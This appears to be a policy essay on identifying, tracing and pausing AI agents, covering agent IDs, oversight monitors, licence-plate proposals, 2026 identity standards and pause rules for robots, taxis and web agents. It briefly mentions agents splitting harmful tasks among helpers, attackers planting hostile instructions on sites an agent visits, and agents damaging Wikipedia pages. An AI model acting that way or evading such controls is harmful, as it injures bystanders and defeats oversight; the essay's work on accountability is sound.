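A number painted on a delivery robot is enough to show whose it is, but a software agent needs something more elaborate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes two connected tools. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links them to an agent. An agent ID labels one running instance of an agent, meaning one user's copy with its own history and tools.

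An agent ID would let a host suspend only the copy causing trouble instead of cutting off everyone who uses the same model. If an agent created helpers to split up a harmful task, the helpers' IDs could lead back to that agent. The IDs need cryptographic protection so that one agent can't pose as another.

Chan and colleagues also want a system for reporting incidents, filtering out spurious reports and responding at scale. They found that people could already report AI incidents to several civil-society databases, but that nothing committed companies or governments to respond. A duty to pause on notice would supply that commitment. They also propose separate channels for agents, which a website could close in an emergency without interrupting its human visitors.

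Chan and colleagues also propose an oversight layer, which is the closest of their proposals to a stop control. It combines a monitor that flags worrying actions with an interface for blocking them. They note that people other than the user could operate it, such as a manager reviewing employees' agents. Letting a stranger use it would be a much larger step.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made three proposals in 2024, which he explains in the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). One is that agents should put their users' interests ahead of those of the companies that supply them. This would protect users but not the woman in the wheelchair, and it might work against her if the robot's customer wants dinner quickly.

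His second proposal is to limit the number of steps an agent may take before a person has to renew it. This copies the internet's "time to live" feature, which makes routers discard data packets that have been passing between them for too long. The limit would stop agents that their owners had forgotten. It might not have stopped MJ Rathbun, whose operator kept sending it short replies and could have renewed it just as easily.

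The third is a kind of licence plate. An agent's network traffic would carry a label showing that it came from an agent and giving a way to reach whoever is behind it. As with a car, people could report the plate without learning the owner's name. Zittrain suggests encouraging operators to use the labels by capping the liability of those who do. The cap would leave some victims without full compensation, so it should not cover harm that an operator causes after ignoring a justified stop.

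In March 2026, a workshop that Zittrain helped to organise took up the idea again. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026), one of its questions was whether agents should have licence plates and how anonymous these should be.

### What the standards of 2026 cover

Governments and engineers have begun to build parts of this machinery, mostly for other purposes, and China has gone furthest. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national framework that includes a single identity system for agents. According to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), the framework consists of seven guidance standards, and officials had issued more than 2,000 traceable identity codes by late July. The framework is mainly meant to let agents from different companies work together. The codes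 could help a bystander trace an agent, but only if someone is required to look them up and pass on the complaint.

Estonia plans to give agents their own identification numbers, a measure that again mainly protects the user. Prime Minister Kristen Michal wants to spare people from handing an assistant their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). An agent with its own number can have narrower permissions, and officials can trace what it does.

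Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how companies should identify agents, limit their permissions and log their actions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft plan that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February. The plan drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. But it covers agents inside organisations. Outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones that matter to a website's volunteers, are left for possible later work.

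A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing ways for bots to prove which company or product they belong to (IETF, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*). Sites would no longer have to rely on the line of text in which a bot identifies itself, which is easy to fake. The group had planned to finish its main specifications by April 2026, but it was still discussing drafts at its July meeting. One reason may be a dispute about the group's scope, which Nottingham (2026) tried to help settle in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*.

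Private projects are also under way. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, has joined one that aims to show who is behind an agent (Constantin, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, 2026). Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents another, which ties agents to domain names and public records, though its specifications are still drafts.

Identification alone does not oblige anyone to act. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn that when authority passes through a chain of agents and platforms, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". A volunteer might learn which company's agent damaged a page and still get no answer from the company.

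### What an identifier reveals about the user

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that an agent's activity may reveal what its user is trying to do as well as which sites the user visits. For example, someone might ask an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several websites could link that agent's requests, they could infer both the medical condition and the job search.

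Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put some people in physical danger. Attackers who learned an agent's ID and usual behavior could also plant hostile instructions on the sites it uses most.

These are strong objections to a public register of users, but a bystander seldom needs the operator's name. The volunteers at Wikipedia needed someone to stop TomWikiAssist, and their questions about who ran it caused a separate dispute. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and forward complaints, much as domain-name registrars forward messages to website owners whose details are private. The agent could show each site a different number, so that sites could not use it to match their records. The intermediary would release the name only to a court, or perhaps after the operator had ignored several notices. It would have to guard its records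 well, because thieves and governments would want them.

The draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further, proposing a way for a website to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a specific sender. That would be enough to exclude bots, but a duty to pause on notice also requires an address for the notice, so a site that wanted both would still need an intermediary.

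### Operators who ignore the rules

An operator who intends harm will not register an agent or answer complaints. Wikipedia's editors have encountered a suspected agent that used what looked like household internet connections. Agents that people run on their own computers are particularly hard to reach because no supplier monitors them. Chan and colleagues hope that reports from people who encounter such agents could make up for this lack of monitoring, but accept that an anonymous agent may leave those people with little to report.

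Zittrain expects an agent without a label to arouse suspicion. A pizza shop that received an order for a thousand pizzas from such an agent would want to know more before filling it. Websites could likewise limit how much an unlabelled visitor may change. But human visitors have no label either, and an agent that works at a person's pace looks much like them. If sites responded by making everyone prove they were human, ordinary readers would lose privacy because of other people's agents.

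A label can also give people false confidence. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to check them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Any register of agents would need someone to test whether the contacts listed on it respond.

Rules are easier to enforce on physical machines, because a city can impound a robot that has no plate. For software, identification and notice will mostly help with operators who are careless or who value their reputation. With other operators, bystanders will still depend on keeping the agent out, on suppliers willing to cut off an account, and on the police.

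### Why the robot, the taxi and the web agent need different rules

Suppose a law let anyone present pause any agent for two minutes. The rule would work well for delivery robots, since a pause would usually just make someone's order slightly late. If someone paused a driverless taxi in a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, it would hold up about 20 of them, possibly including an ambulance. The rule would be nearly useless for web agents, because the agent would resume before volunteers could check a batch of references.

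A delivery robot should have a pause button that someone can reach from a wheelchair, along with an identification plate and a telephone number. The operator would check the robot's cameras before restarting it and would bear the cost when someone stops it by honest mistake. Wheelchair users also need to be able to ask the operator to move a robot that has stopped in their path. City staff could order a longer stop for a robot that keeps causing trouble.

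An outside button on the taxi would be useful mainly when the car has already stopped, because nobody can reach it while the car is moving. Anyone who saw a person under the wheels could press it to keep the car still until a remote employee had looked. The employee could let the car drive on after confirming that nobody was in danger, which would protect a passenger from someone using the button to trap her. The power to order longer stops or clear a whole street should stay with emergency officials, who can find out where a stationary car would do more harm.

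The web agent needs a slower procedure. The site's administrators would block it, and anyone affected could send its operator a complaint through an intermediary. The operator would have to pause the agent's work on that site while checking the complaint, which might take several days. If the operator did not respond, the complaint would go to whoever supplied the model or the computers. A text that anyone could post to halt every agent that read it would be a poor substitute, because it would stop too many harmless agents.
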